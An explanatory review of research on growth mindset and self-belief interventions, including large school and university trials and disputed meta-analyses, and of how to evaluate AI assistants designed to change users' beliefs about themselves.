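# Evaluating AI systems built to change users' beliefs about themselves

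## Self-beliefs, mindset programmes and the assistants built on them

A self-belief is a person's belief about themselves, for example about their ability, worth, character or capacity to change. Psychologists have tried for more than two decades to change self-beliefs for people's benefit, mostly with short lessons for school pupils and university students. Some developers now build AI assistants with the same aim. Such an assistant might try to persuade users that their abilities can grow, or that their judgement is fallible. An assistant built for this purpose is a designed system. An ordinary assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that may change self-beliefs even though its developers didn't intend it to. The developer of a designed system needs to know whether it helps its users, has no effect, or harms some of them.

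### One pupil and three replies

Suppose a pupil gets 65% on the first maths test of the year and types to a tutoring assistant, "I am just bad at maths." The developer could have designed the assistant to reassure the pupil that many people struggle with maths and that the pupil does well in other subjects. It could instead explain how ability grows with practice, better methods and help from others. Or it could describe accurately what the pupil can and cannot yet do, for example that the pupil is secure with fractions but makes mistakes on equations with an unknown on both sides, and should work on those next. A kind teacher might give any of these responses, but they affect different beliefs.

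The lesson on growth addresses a belief about whether ability can change. A growth mindset is the belief that an ability or trait can be developed, and a fixed mindset is the belief that it cannot. Yeager and Dweck (2020) explain in *What Can Be Learned From Growth Mindset Controversies?* that researchers usually measure mindset by asking how far people agree that they have a certain amount of intelligence and can do little to change it. They treat the answer as a point on a continuum, and a person's position on it can change over time.

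The accurate account bears mostly on self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a particular thing. *Self-efficacy beliefs of medical students*, a critical review, follows the psychologist Albert Bandura in limiting the term to beliefs about future actions in a specific domain, and to what a person can do rather than the results they expect. Self-efficacy and mindset don't always go together. A pupil may be sure that mathematical ability grows but have little confidence about tomorrow's test, while another feels confident about it because they think they were born clever.

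Reassurance targets self-worth, a person's overall sense of their own value. Another kind of self-belief concerns a person's character, such as whether they are shy or hostile and whether that could change. These beliefs matter outside school too. In *Mindsets*, Dweck and Yeager (2019) describe experiments in which people who regarded prejudice as a fixed trait were less interested in mixing with other racial groups, and more anxious when they did, regardless of how prejudiced they were.

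The pupil's one sentence may express several of these beliefs, and a reply that improves one can worsen another. An accurate account might rightly lower the pupil's confidence about equations. A growth message could also work well and still promise more than the evidence allows. *Beyond standardized measures*, a study of skills training in German schools, points out that cognitive ability is substantially heritable and fairly stable over time, though not fixed. Dweck and Yeager say explicitly that their research concerns the effects of believing in malleability and does not directly test how malleable people are.

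### How a trial compares the replies

In an experiment close to the pupil's case, Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012, *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math*) asked 54 students at a selective American university to imagine a calculus professor handing back a test marked 65%. All the students read that the professor thought them talented in general and cared about them. For one group, the professor added that not everyone is a "math person" and promised to call on them less and set easier tasks. For another, the professor advised them to change their study strategies and consider a tutor, and promised harder tasks. The remaining students read nothing further.

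This is a small randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. In *Beliefs, Affordances, and Adolescent Development*, Hecht, Yeager and colleagues (2021) explain that people who already hold different beliefs may also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the belief. Randomly assigned groups avoid this problem because they are, on average, alike at the start.

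The comparison condition is what people in the trial receive if they do not get the treatment under test. Here it was the caring words alone. The choice matters because some of any benefit over a waiting list could come simply from having been given something. *The efficacy of an online self‐administered single session intervention* (Ball, Meiser‐Stedman and colleagues, 2025) used a waiting list to test an online growth mindset video programme for British teenagers. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, a re-examination of earlier trials, describes a stricter design. The programme taught teenagers for about 25 minutes that personality can change, and the comparison group spent as long reading and writing about how the brain adjusts to new physical surroundings. For the pupil with the 65%, the growth lesson could pass a trial against silence and still fail one against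 the accurate account.

In the professor experiment, students rated how encouraged and motivated they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean was 3.33 after the consoling reply, 4.45 after the caring words alone and 5.26 after the advice. Researchers convert such gaps to an effect size (d or g) to compare them with results on other scales. The effect size is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The consoling reply lowered motivation by 1.12 points relative to the caring words, and the standard deviation in the caring-words group was 1.43, so the effect size is about 0.8. Dividing by the average standard deviation of the two groups instead gives about 0.7, so it is worth checking which divisor a study used.

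Students who read the consoling reply also expected a lower final grade, about 71% compared with 78% for those who read the caring words. *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck* (Bonilla, 2025) repeated the experiment with 54 Stanford undergraduates and again found that consolation lowered both motivation and expected grades, with larger drops than in the original. Advice did not motivate students detectably more than the caring words in either experiment, although groups this small could reveal only large differences. Kindness by itself seems to have done no harm. The experiments cannot show whether the remark about "math people" or the easier work caused the harm, because the consoling reply contained both.

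An effect size of 0.8 would be extraordinary in a school, but feelings just after an imagined conversation are far easier to change than grades months later. Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) argue in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement* that 0.20 is large for real educational outcomes, about as much as a year of classroom learning adds to the test scores of American 14- and 15-year-olds.

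Average effects can also hide differences between people. A moderator is a characteristic of a person or setting, measured before treatment, that the effect varies with. If the growth lesson raises the marks of pupils with poor previous grades and does nothing for the rest, previous grades are a moderator. Mindset researchers have a theoretical reason to expect this. Yeager and Dweck describe mindset theory as a theory about how people respond to challenges and setbacks, and pupils who find school easy face few of them.

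### The chain from message to outcome

Every system designed to change self-beliefs assumes that a message changes a belief, the changed belief changes behaviour, and the changed behaviour improves an outcome the user cares about. For the pupil, the lesson would have to make maths ability seem improvable, that belief would have to lead the pupil to try harder exercises and ask more questions, and the extra work would have to raise the next mark. The professor experiments stopped well short of showing this whole chain, since nobody in them sat a test.

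The chain can fail at the start, because people do not always take from a message what its author intended. Rattan and colleagues' consoling professor never mentioned fixed ability, but students still rated the professor's belief in it at 4.73 on a six-point scale, against 2.86 after the caring words. Dweck and Yeager recount that a student of Dweck's, Kyla Haimovitz, found little if any correlation between parents' mindsets and their children's. How parents reacted to a child's failures predicted the child's mindset much better. Dweck and Yeager also describe teachers who professed a growth mindset but praised effort even when it wasn't working, which could leave the pupil feeling incompetent. Even an assistant with well-written instructions about growth could make the same mistake when responding to a wrong answer.

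A new belief may also fail to change behaviour. Hecht and colleagues compare the "beliefs alone" hypothesis, that people can profit from a helpful belief almost anywhere, with the hypothesis that people act on it only where their surroundings permit and invite them to. They think the evidence favours the second. An older study from the University of Hong Kong, which taught entirely in English, suggests why. Among students with weak English, those with a growth mindset were much keener on a remedial English course than those with a fixed mindset, but their keenness could improve their English only if someone offered the course. A new belief does sometimes change behaviour. *Reducing academic cheating through growth mindset*, for example, reports a randomised trial in which a single session strengthened university students' growth mindset and reduced cheating in exams.

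Alam, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2026), in *The (Lack of) Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset Interventions*, ran four experiments with nearly 12,000 students at two Canadian universities. Some students completed a module on growth mindset, and others completed one on the worry of not fitting in. Neither grades nor persistence through university improved. Yet a follow-up survey showed stronger growth mindset attitudes among students who had taken the growth mindset module, according to *Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset interventions among college students* (2026), a commentary on the paper. These students took in the message, but they may not have changed how they studied, or the change may have made no difference to their grades. Alam and colleagues suggest that fixed beliefs may not have been holding the students back. The commentary criticises the initial survey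 for not asking about mindset, which leaves no direct way to see whether students who began with a fixed mindset gained anything.

Even when a message changes a self-belief and that belief affects achievement, the effect on achievement tends to be smaller than the effect on the belief. Valentine, DuBois and Cooper (2004), in *The relation between self-beliefs and academic achievement*, pooled studies that followed students over time. Among students with equal initial achievement, a self-belief one standard deviation more positive went with later achievement only 0.08 standard deviations higher. If that relation were wholly causal, a message that moved a self-belief by a third of a standard deviation would raise achievement by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Mindset may affect achievement more than self-beliefs in general do. In the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large American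 trial, a belief shift of 0.33 standard deviations among lower-achieving pupils came with a grade gain of 0.11. The grade gain was still only a third the size of the belief shift, and a developer who measured only beliefs would miss the difference.

### Where mindset programmes came from

The theory began in the 1970s, when the American psychologist Carol Dweck and colleagues observed that some children gave up after setbacks while others of equal ability seemed to enjoy the difficulty. Children who blamed failure on a lack of ability persisted less. In the following decade, Dweck's group traced the difference to whether children wanted to prove their ability or improve it. Dweck and a doctoral student, Mary Bandura, then noticed that these goals implied different views of ability, the first as a fixed quantity and the second as something a person can build. Dweck initially called these views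 "implicit theories" of intelligence and later renamed them fixed and growth mindsets.

In about 2000, researchers began teaching pupils a growth mindset to see whether it would help them cope with difficulty. Joshua Aronson and colleagues taught college students over several sessions that the brain gets stronger with exercise, like a muscle, and had them write encouraging letters to struggling younger pupils. African American students who took part later earned higher grades than those in the comparison groups. Other teams ran workshops for 12- and 13-year-olds, again with gains in grades or test scores. Workshops need trained adults, which limited how many pupils they could reach, so from about 2010 Yeager and colleagues moved the lesson online.

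A modern mindset programme is usually a short lesson or exercise, generally under an hour, that teaches a growth mindset. The version in the national study consisted of two sessions of about 25 minutes each, roughly three weeks apart. Pupils read about how the brain changes with learning, and about older students and admired adults who had adopted the idea. They then explained the idea in writing to an imagined younger pupil who was struggling. Psychologists call this technique "saying-is-believing", because people tend to persuade themselves of what they argue to others. The programme never told pupils outright to work harder. The comparison group did a similar exercise about brain functions that did not cover beliefs about intelligence.

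The text is short but took years to write. Dweck and Yeager describe testing variants of the wording on about 3,000 people and interviewing or observing about 300 more. They found that explaining only the growth mindset worked better than explaining both mindsets. They doubt that the finished version would transfer easily to colleges or workplaces without further development. Researchers have since adapted the format to other beliefs and habits, including the belief that personality can change and, in *A strategic mindset predicts and promotes effective learning and academic performance*, the habit of asking oneself how to do a task better.

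Mindset programmes are the best-tested precedent for an AI system designed to change self-beliefs. They target the same beliefs, they reach pupils through a screen without a teacher, and researchers have tested them repeatedly in randomised trials. *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* describes two rival reviews of these trials, one covering 53 samples and the other 79. The reviewers disagree sharply about what the trials show together.

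### What changes when the programme can talk

A designed system can be very easy to make. In Getting Smart's *Can AI Tutors Promote a True Growth Mindset?*, the retired education executive David Ross describes his "Growth Mindset Coach". It is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that follows instructions its maker writes in ordinary language. Ross instructed it that every ability can grow and that it should "always redirect fixed-mindset statements" into growth-oriented ones. If the pupil with the 65% said "I am just bad at maths", the coach would have to reframe the statement whether it expressed a passing mood or fairly summarised three years' results. Dweck and Yeager are more cautious, writing that giving up is sometimes wise and that people should always question persistence without progress. Ross had not yet looked at how the coach performed with users. Other designed systems, including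 a chatbot for schools in Bangalore, have come closer to a proper evaluation.

The obvious attraction of AI assistants is that they can tailor what they say to each user. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) note in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* that earlier chatbots picked their replies from a predefined set, whereas language models can respond to what the user has said and bring psychological programmes to many people at low cost. A mindset programme gives every pupil the same story about the brain, but an assistant can talk to a pupil about a bad mark in fractions minutes after they receive it.

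Whether tailoring helps needs to be tested in each case. *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) reports a randomised trial of classroom chatbots with 2,440 secondary students. A chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share of students completing a module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5.0. The trial concerned engagement with coursework, so it is only indirect evidence about self-beliefs. But because two chatbots for the same classrooms had opposite effects, it is risky to rely on a trial of a different product. The higher completion rate also came with only a small gain in test scores, as the offer of the tailored chatbot raised immediate scores by 0.06 standard deviations.

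The online programmes gave pupils one or two sessions, whereas an assistant can return to the same theme every evening for a year. That repetition might make the belief last, or it might lead pupils to ignore the message. Developers cannot predict which from trials of a 50-minute programme.

The hardest change for an evaluator is that the content varies from user to user. In the national study, Yeager and colleagues could report that pupils in the median school saw 97% of the programme's screens, and everyone knew what was on them. A conversational system has no fixed set of screens. Two pupils who type the same complaint may get different replies, and a new version of the underlying model may change the replies for everybody. This especially complicates the search for moderators. If pupils with low grades gain less from an assistant than their classmates do, the cause may be a difference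 in the pupils or in what the assistant told them. To separate the two, a developer has to keep the model version constant during the trial and read the conversations.

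## Large trials of mindset programmes and their replications

Every pupil in a mindset programme sees the same screens, so any difference in how much they gain must come from the pupils, their surroundings or chance. Yeager and colleagues designed the National Study of Learning Mindsets to find such differences. In the 2015–16 school year, they tested the two-session online programme on ninth-graders (aged 14 or 15) in American public schools. Most large trials since then have found smaller effects or none, and researchers disagree about why.

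### The National Study of Learning Mindsets

A research company, ICF, drew 139 schools at random from about 12,000 and recruited as many as it could. Sixty-five schools, with 12,490 pupils, took part and supplied grades. These schools closely matched the national population on eight official measures of pupils' backgrounds and achievement, although they could still have differed in other ways, such as how keen their head teachers were. Software assigned each pupil at random to the programme or to the lesson on brain functions, and neither pupils nor teachers knew the purpose of the study. A second organisation, MDRC, turned the schools' records into comparable grades without knowing how its decisions would affect the result. Yeager and colleagues also preregistered the study by publicly committing, before they analysed the data, to a particular outcome, group of pupils and set of statistical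 tests, which left them little room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

The main prediction concerned the 6,320 pupils whose earlier grades were at or below their school's median. These pupils were more likely to be struggling and had more room to improve. At the end of the year, those who had taken the programme averaged 0.10 grade points higher than the comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.04 to 0.16. A gain of 0.10 is slightly more than a pupil gets by moving from a B to a B+ in one of the four core subjects. The share of these lower-achieving pupils with a D or F average fell from 46% to 41%.

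Pupils in the upper half gained only 0.01 points, indistinguishable from zero, but they may have become more likely to take advanced maths. In the 41 schools with suitable records, 36% of all pupils took it the following year with the programme and 33% without it. This gain was largest in the highest-achieving schools, where the programme had done least for grades. Yeager and colleagues had not preregistered the enrolment analysis and call it exploratory, so it needed a fresh test. But if they had looked only at grades, they would have missed a possible benefit to stronger schools.

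A group of statisticians then reanalysed the data without knowing the hypotheses or what the variables stood for. Their Bayesian model started from the assumption that the programme had no effect and that its effect hardly varied, then revised that assumption in light of the data. They still estimated a probability of at least 99.9% that lower achievers benefited on average.

### Schools and teachers as moderators

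The programme shifted pupils' beliefs by similar amounts in all the schools, but its effect on grades varied. The differences in grades therefore probably arose later, when pupils tried to act on their new beliefs. Yeager and colleagues had named two possible moderators in advance, one of which was the school's overall achievement. Lower achievers gained less in high-achieving schools, perhaps because those schools already did a lot to prevent failure. The researchers had also expected small gains in the lowest-achieving schools, where teaching might be too poor for motivation to help. They did not find this, but they had too few such schools to be sure.

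The other moderator was the peer norm, or how willing pupils at the school were to take on hard work. Yeager and colleagues measured it at the end of the second session by having pupils put together a maths worksheet from problems labelled either as easy or as hard but instructive. A school's norm was the average number of hard problems its comparison pupils chose. In low- and medium-achieving schools, lower achievers gained 0.18 grade points where the norm was in the top quarter and 0.14 where it was in the next quarter. Pupils' private beliefs about intelligence did not moderate the effect in this way. This may be because pupils can see whether their classmates attempt hard problems but cannot see what they believe.

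Teachers' beliefs also seem to matter. Yeager, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Teacher Mindsets Help Explain Where a Growth Mindset Intervention Does and Doesn't Work*, matched 9,167 maths grades from the national study to 223 teachers. The teachers had rated two statements, including one that top maths students need a talent that can't be taught. The programme raised maths grades by 0.11 points among pupils whose teachers were one standard deviation above average in growth mindset. For pupils whose teachers were one standard deviation below average, the estimate was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Both groups of pupils had finished the sessions with similarly strong growth mindsets. In a separate survey of 368 teachers, those with more of a fixed mindset were more likely to endorse telling a struggling pupil that it is fine not to be a "math person". A similar consoling reply demotivated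 students in the professor experiment.

The "fixed" teachers in this comparison held fairly moderate views. They scored about 4 on a scale where 6 is the strongest growth mindset, and only five teachers scored below 3, so the study provides little evidence about classrooms where the teacher firmly believes that ability is fixed. Pupils were also not randomly assigned to teachers, so something else about the teachers could explain the pattern. The result held when the researchers adjusted for teachers' qualifications, reasoning ability, racial bias and knowledge of how to teach maths. They had planned the analysis from the start of the project but did not preregister it separately.

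Researchers have to change the setting to show that it makes the difference. *Growth-Mindset Intervention Delivered by Teachers Boosts Achievement in Early Adolescence* reports a trial with 1,996 pupils and 50 teachers in which the teachers both taught the growth mindset and tried to make their classrooms more supportive of it. Struggling pupils' grades improved, but because the trial combined the two changes, it cannot separate the effect of the lessons from that of the classroom. Hecht, Bryan and Yeager (2023), in *A values-aligned intervention fosters growth mindset–supportive teaching and reduces inequality*, aimed their programme at the teachers and report more supportive teaching and smaller gaps between groups of pupils.

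### The independent analysis

MDRC also did its own evaluation of the national study. *Using a Growth Mindset Intervention to Help Ninth-Graders* (Zhu, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) followed the preregistered plan but left out two schools with unclear records, capped extreme sampling weights and, when comparing lower and higher achievers, set aside pupils with no earlier grades. Among 11,888 pupils, the average effect was 0.05 grade points, or 0.04 standard deviations. Lower achievers gained 0.06 points rather than 0.10, and higher achievers gained essentially nothing. When the team estimated which half the pupils without earlier grades belonged to, the gain for lower achievers was 0.07.

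Zhu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as substantively consistent, and both show a benefit to lower achievers. The size of that benefit is less certain, because defensible choices about the same data reduced it by up to 40%. A developer using the study as a benchmark can expect a benefit of between 0.06 and 0.10 points, and only for pupils in the lower half.

Their results on schools are harder to interpret. Pupils gained 0.09 points on average in schools where the peer norm was above the median and lost 0.01 in the others. Chance would very rarely produce this contrast, yet a general test for variation between schools detected none. Both results can hold because the general test pools every difference among 63 schools, most of it noise, while a test of one predicted pattern can detect a weaker signal. The case for peer norms therefore depends heavily on Yeager and colleagues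 having predicted them beforehand. The corresponding general test in their own analysis only just reached statistical significance.

It is also unclear whether pupils who begin with a fixed mindset gain more. In an exploratory analysis, Yeager and colleagues found larger maths gains for these pupils, with a gain of 0.16 points when they also had a growth-minded teacher. Zhu and colleagues found a maths gain of 0.09 points for pupils with more of a fixed mindset and 0.04 for the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore weak for having an assistant give its growth message only to users who express a fixed mindset.

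### New trials in schools and universities

A second analysis of the same pupils cannot show whether other pupils would benefit. *How Can We Inspire Nations of Learners?* (Rege and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest new test, which tried a similar online programme with a sample of 6,541 students from nearly all the upper secondary schools in two Norwegian counties. The programme again raised enrolment in advanced maths, which strengthens the exploratory American finding. The effect depended on when and how schools let students opt into the advanced course.

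*Changing Mindsets* (Foliano et al., 2019) tested a different format in 101 primary schools in England, with about 5,000 pupils aged 10 and 11. Teachers in a randomly assigned half of the schools were trained to give a series of growth mindset lessons. Their pupils made no more progress in national tests of maths and English than pupils in the comparison schools. Many teachers in the comparison schools already knew about growth mindset and used it, which may have reduced the difference between the groups.

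*Growth-Mindset Interventions at Scale* (Ganimian, 2020) reports one of the largest trials outside rich countries, with 202 public secondary schools in the Argentine province of Salta. Officials from the education ministry visited 12th-grade classes in the programme schools. Students read a passage on how practice develops the brain, wrote to a classmate about its lessons and put their letters up around a poster. Two months later, the ministry's regular survey and national tests showed no effect on how hard students found schoolwork, their self-efficacy, their effort or their scores. Ganimian could rule out a gain of more than 0.07 standard deviations in maths or reading. The effect varied little with the schools' resources or the support they gave to weaker students.

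These results are less contradictory than they seem, because the average effect across all American pupils was only 0.04 standard deviations, which the Argentine trial could not rule out. Students in the Argentine trial may also not have absorbed the message that intelligence can grow. The passage they read had been written for seventh-graders in New York. Ganimian checked that 12th-graders could understand it by trying it on 15 students outside the trial, but students in the trial did not have to summarise it in their own words, unlike pupils in the American study. He also estimates that only about 60% of students completed the exercise. The survey did not directly ask students whether they believed intelligence can grow, so it cannot show whether they absorbed the message. Ganimian did find signs that the programme made schoolwork seem harder to girls and lowered self-efficacy among girls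 and students from poor families. With so many comparisons, some of these results could be due to chance, but developers should check for similar effects.

Ganimian also describes a trial by Outes and colleagues in 800 Peruvian schools. Maths scores rose by 0.05 standard deviations, but reading scores did not rise. The gain came from one region, Ancash. Schools there carried out the programme more faithfully than schools in the other two regions, but Ancash was also the most rural of the three, so the reason for its gain is uncertain.

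Results at universities have been weaker. In *Failure to Replicate* (2020), students at a diverse American university received either a mindset message or one about study skills. The researchers found no meaningful difference in grades, credits or retention, overall or among minority, low-income or first-generation students. This was a demanding comparison, because advice on studying might itself help. However, a government evidence review, summarised in IES's *Is believing in yourself enough?* (2022), rated the effects of mindset programmes on college achievement as potentially positive.

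The Canadian experiments by Alam and colleagues were much larger than the American university trial. Between 2015 and 2019, the team recruited nearly 12,000 students from first-year economics courses at the University of Toronto and York University. Students earned 1–2% of their course grade for completing the survey and module. The growth mindset module included an explanation of how the brain learns, accounts from older students and a written reflection. *Efficacy of Social Belonging and Growth Mindset interventions among college students* reports an effect on the final course grade of 0.1 points out of 100, indistinguishable from zero. The pooled effect on graduation within five years was also close to zero, though estimated less precisely. Alam and colleagues used machine learning to search for groups of students who benefited more than others and found no meaningful variation.

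### Social belonging and the college setting

The other module in the Canadian experiments told students that worries about fitting in are common and usually fade. It did not help there, but a similar programme has worked in the United States. *Where and with whom does a brief social-belonging intervention promote progress* (Walton, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of that programme with 26,911 students at 22 institutions. Students completed it online in under 30 minutes before starting college. The programme raised the share who finished their first year as full-time students, especially in groups that had historically progressed at lower rates.

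The programme worked only where the college gave a student's own group opportunities to belong. A campus may offer these to some groups and not to others, so the programme may work for one student and not for another in the same lecture hall. Kroeper's (2025) review of what creates such opportunities considers the representation of a student's group, relationships and an inclusive culture. The message that worries about belonging will pass may be more accurate for students who have these things. An assistant that gave everyone this reassurance would be making a false prediction for some users.

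The contrast with Canada fits this account but does not confirm it. Two universities are too few to show which features of a university matter, and the Canadian students took the module during a course rather than before arriving.

### Programmes aimed at depression

Researchers have also taught teenagers that personality and feelings can change, hoping to relieve depression. *Virtual Reality and Web-Based Growth Mindset Interventions for Adolescent Depression* (Schleider, Mullarkey and Weisz, 2019) describes an earlier trial in which a single online session reduced symptoms among teenagers who had many. Symptoms fell in those who felt more in control of their lives after the session, but not significantly in those who did not. The teenagers who felt more in control may have been the ones who would have recovered anyway. The researchers measured this change after the session, so it is not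 a moderator and does not establish that the programme works for people who respond to it in this way.

Schleider and colleagues later ran a much larger trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, which *A Scoping Review of Trauma-Informed Pediatric Interventions* summarises. They assigned 2,452 American teenagers aged 13 to 16, 88% of them female, to one of three online sessions. One taught that personal traits can change, another encouraged teenagers to do things they valued and enjoyed, and the third was a placebo. Three months later, both active sessions had reduced depressive symptoms and hopelessness more than the placebo. They did not differ significantly on these outcomes, although the mindset session reduced anxiety more. Attention alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, because both sessions outperformed the placebo. But the activity session relieved depression about as well without teaching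 mindset, so the improvement may not have come from the belief that traits can change.

Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Healthy Minds* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers recruited 833 Americans aged 14 to 16 through Instagram in autumn 2021. Half took a 20-minute mindset module, and the rest took one of similar length on sexual health and consent. At the start, 72% scored in the depressed range. Six months later the figure was about 68% in both groups, and average symptoms did not differ significantly either.

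The results of the two trials are compatible. An effect present at three months could have faded by six, and Healthy Minds was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Even if everyone had answered the final survey, chance could have moved the difference in depression rates by about six percentage points in either direction. But this evidence would not justify a developer in promising lasting relief from depression.

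How participants are recruited may also affect the results. Lorenzo-Luaces and Peipert (2025), in *Are online workers amenable to digital interventions?*, report that three large trials of single-session online mental health programmes found no meaningful effect among people who do paid tasks online. The researchers had not selected participants for wanting to learn new skills, so the programmes might still help people who seek treatment. An assistant that raises the subject of change with every user will reach many people who were not looking to change.

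### Two explanations for the mixed results

One explanation is that mindset programmes work where the setting supports the new belief and fail elsewhere. Another is that the early results were too optimistic and the true effect is small nearly everywhere. We cannot tell from average effects which is right. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the overall average gain of 0.05 points combines a gain of 0.09 in schools with a strong peer norm and a loss of 0.01 in the rest. A gain of 0.05 in every school would have produced the same average.

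The preregistered result on peer norms is the best evidence that setting matters. The findings on teachers, Norwegian course rules and opportunities to belong also support this. The Canadian study found no variation, but this does little to weaken the case because it looked across different students at only two universities. In Ganimian's trial of 202 Argentine schools, those with more resources did not gain more. But the trial did not test peer norms, and if students did not adopt the belief, a supportive school could not help them act on it.

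This flexibility is also the explanation's weakness. After a programme fails, researchers can nearly always find something unsupportive about the setting, and the features that mattered have changed from trial to trial. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to name the supportive schools in advance, in a new sample, and show that the same feature again predicts the gains.

There are good reasons to think the early results were too optimistic. Ganimian notes that most of the early evidence came from small trials in whichever schools were available. Yeager and colleagues observe that most programmes that succeed in such trials have weaker effects or none when scaled up. Part of the decline may instead come from shorter programmes, since the early workshops took many hours and the online version takes less than one. But the national study makes it hard to argue that the true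 effect is zero everywhere, and an effect of 0.04 standard deviations is not unusually small for education. Yeager and colleagues cite a group of promising American secondary-school programmes that had a median effect of 0.03 and typically cost several thousand dollars per pupil.

The two explanations are compatible. Most plausibly, the average effect is small, much smaller than the first trials suggested, and somewhat larger in supportive settings. The evidence for a larger effect in supportive settings comes mainly from American students starting high school or college.

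### What each explanation predicts for an assistant

If the setting determines whether a designed system works, a developer who releases one to every pupil who wants it will help those whose teachers and classmates welcome hard questions and do little for the others. In the American data, the less supportive schools showed no gain but no clear loss, so the most likely harm there is wasted time. Improving the system's wording would not solve the problem. The developer would need to know where users study and might do more good by working with their teachers.

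Unlike a 50-minute programme, an assistant is also part of a pupil's setting. If it marks homework and chooses the next exercise, it can give credit for correcting a mistake and offer harder problems when the pupil is ready. That might supply some of the support that a classroom lacks, but it might also fail, because the pupil's grades and standing with classmates still depend on other people. None of these trials tested whether an assistant can supply that support.

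If the early results were simply too optimistic, the system will have a small effect almost everywhere, and the developer's first trial will probably look better than later ones. Detecting a small effect also requires a very large trial. By the usual statistical standards, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations requires about 400 users in each group. An effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 in each, although adjusting for earlier grades can reduce the number. A developer who tested the system on 800 pupils and found no difference could rule out a large benefit, but not one the size of the American average.

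## Pooled analyses and the dispute over who benefits

Combining many trials may reveal an effect too small for a single trial to detect. A meta-analysis does this by averaging their results, giving more weight to more precise trials. In autumn 2022 Psychological Bulletin published two meta-analyses of mindset programmes. One team concluded that the programmes help the people expected to need them most, and the other that the apparent benefits may not be real.

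### Similar estimates, opposite conclusions

Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions*, paid particular attention to focal groups, the participants whom a trial's researchers singled out as likely to benefit, such as pupils with low grades. According to *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, the effect on academic performance was 0.14 in focal groups when the programme ran as intended, and 0.04 in other groups. Burnette and colleagues also wrote that null and even negative effects on achievement are to be expected. The Hechinger Report's *Does growth mindset matter* notes that students' performance and well-being got worse in a few of the studies.

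*Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* quotes a 95% prediction interval of −0.08 to 0.35, the range in which the effect of a similar future programme would probably fall. It also quotes 0.14 as the effect on achievement in general, without mentioning that this figure applies to focal groups in well-delivered programmes.

Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022), in *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, pooled 63 studies with 97,672 students. The average effect was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.09. It was 0.04 in the 13 studies where students' mindsets measurably shifted and 0.02 in the six highest-quality studies, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Macnamara and Burgoyne attributed the apparent benefits to poor study design, flawed reporting and bias.

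These estimates differ much less than the conclusions drawn from them. An effect of 0.05 for everyone is nearly the same as 0.04 outside the focal groups. Macnamara and Burgoyne also found an effect of 0.15 among students from poor families and 0.04 among the rest, a contrast much like the one Burnette and colleagues reported. But the interval for the poorer students ran from almost zero to 0.30, and chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, so they declined to conclude that poorer students gain more. Students with low grades or at risk of failing gained 0.07, barely more than the 0.05 among students facing no particular challenge.

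### Which studies count

Burnette and colleagues included 32 studies of achievement, and Macnamara and Burgoyne included about twice as many. Macnamara and Burgoyne counted at least 23 studies that met both teams' criteria but were missing from Burnette and colleagues' analysis. They also searched widely for unpublished work, and 62% of the reports they included had not appeared in a journal or book.

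When the published version of a study left out participants, the pooled analysis used an earlier version that included them. This mattered most for the National Study of Learning Mindsets, whose main paper concentrated on lower achievers. The earlier draft also included 6,222 other pupils, among whom the effect was −0.01. Including them makes sense for estimating the effect on pupils in general, but it lowers the average and does little to show whether struggling pupils benefit.

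Macnamara and Burgoyne also preferred results from participants who actually received the programme. In the Peruvian trial, 161 of the 400 schools assigned to the programme never received the materials or never used them. The effects were 0.03 and 0.01 in the schools that took part, but 0.11 and 0.08 in the original researchers' analysis of all 400. Adding untreated schools would not normally increase the effect, so Macnamara and Burgoyne were right to question it. But the schools that took part may have differed from the others, so excluding the others weakens the protection of random assignment. Macnamara and Burgoyne themselves recommend reporting both results.

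### How to score quality

They scored each study on ten criteria, including whether the comparison group had its own activity, whether teachers and students knew who was getting the programme, and whether any author stood to gain financially. No study met all ten. As planned in advance, they lowered the threshold until at least five studies qualified, which produced the set of six that met at least 60% of the criteria.

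The average of 0.02 in these six studies is weak evidence that the programmes do nothing. Its confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.10, which includes an effect twice the overall average. About nine in ten of the students came from the National Study. The other five studies had only about 1,100 students between them, but the averaging method gives small trials more weight than their share of students. Two of the five had large negative effects, −0.33 and −0.68, which pulled the average down.

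Some criteria also concern why a programme works. Only 6% of the samples had a comparison group that received everything except the message that a trait can change. In the others, students in the programme might also have received study tips or encouragement to work harder. A school buying the whole package may not care which part helps, but the developer of a designed system should. Macnamara and Burgoyne describe a trial by Polley in which both groups got the same advice and encouragement, but only one was taught that the brain grows stronger with learning. The groups' achievement did not differ significantly. An assistant that gave good study advice without the growth message might do just as well as one that included it.

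Another 230 analyses covered other combinations of the criteria. No set of studies that met three or more criteria showed a significant benefit. But these sets overlapped heavily, and stricter criteria left fewer studies, which would make even an unchanged effect harder to detect.

### Correcting for missing studies

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. One sign is that small trials show larger effects than big ones, since a small trial needs a large effect to look convincing. Macnamara and Burgoyne found this pattern and corrected for it in two ways. In the first, they estimated that ten studies with below-average effects were missing and added estimated results for them, which reduced the average effect to 0.03. In the second, they fitted a line relating each study's effect to its imprecision and used it to estimate the effect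 in a perfectly precise study, which was 0.01. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

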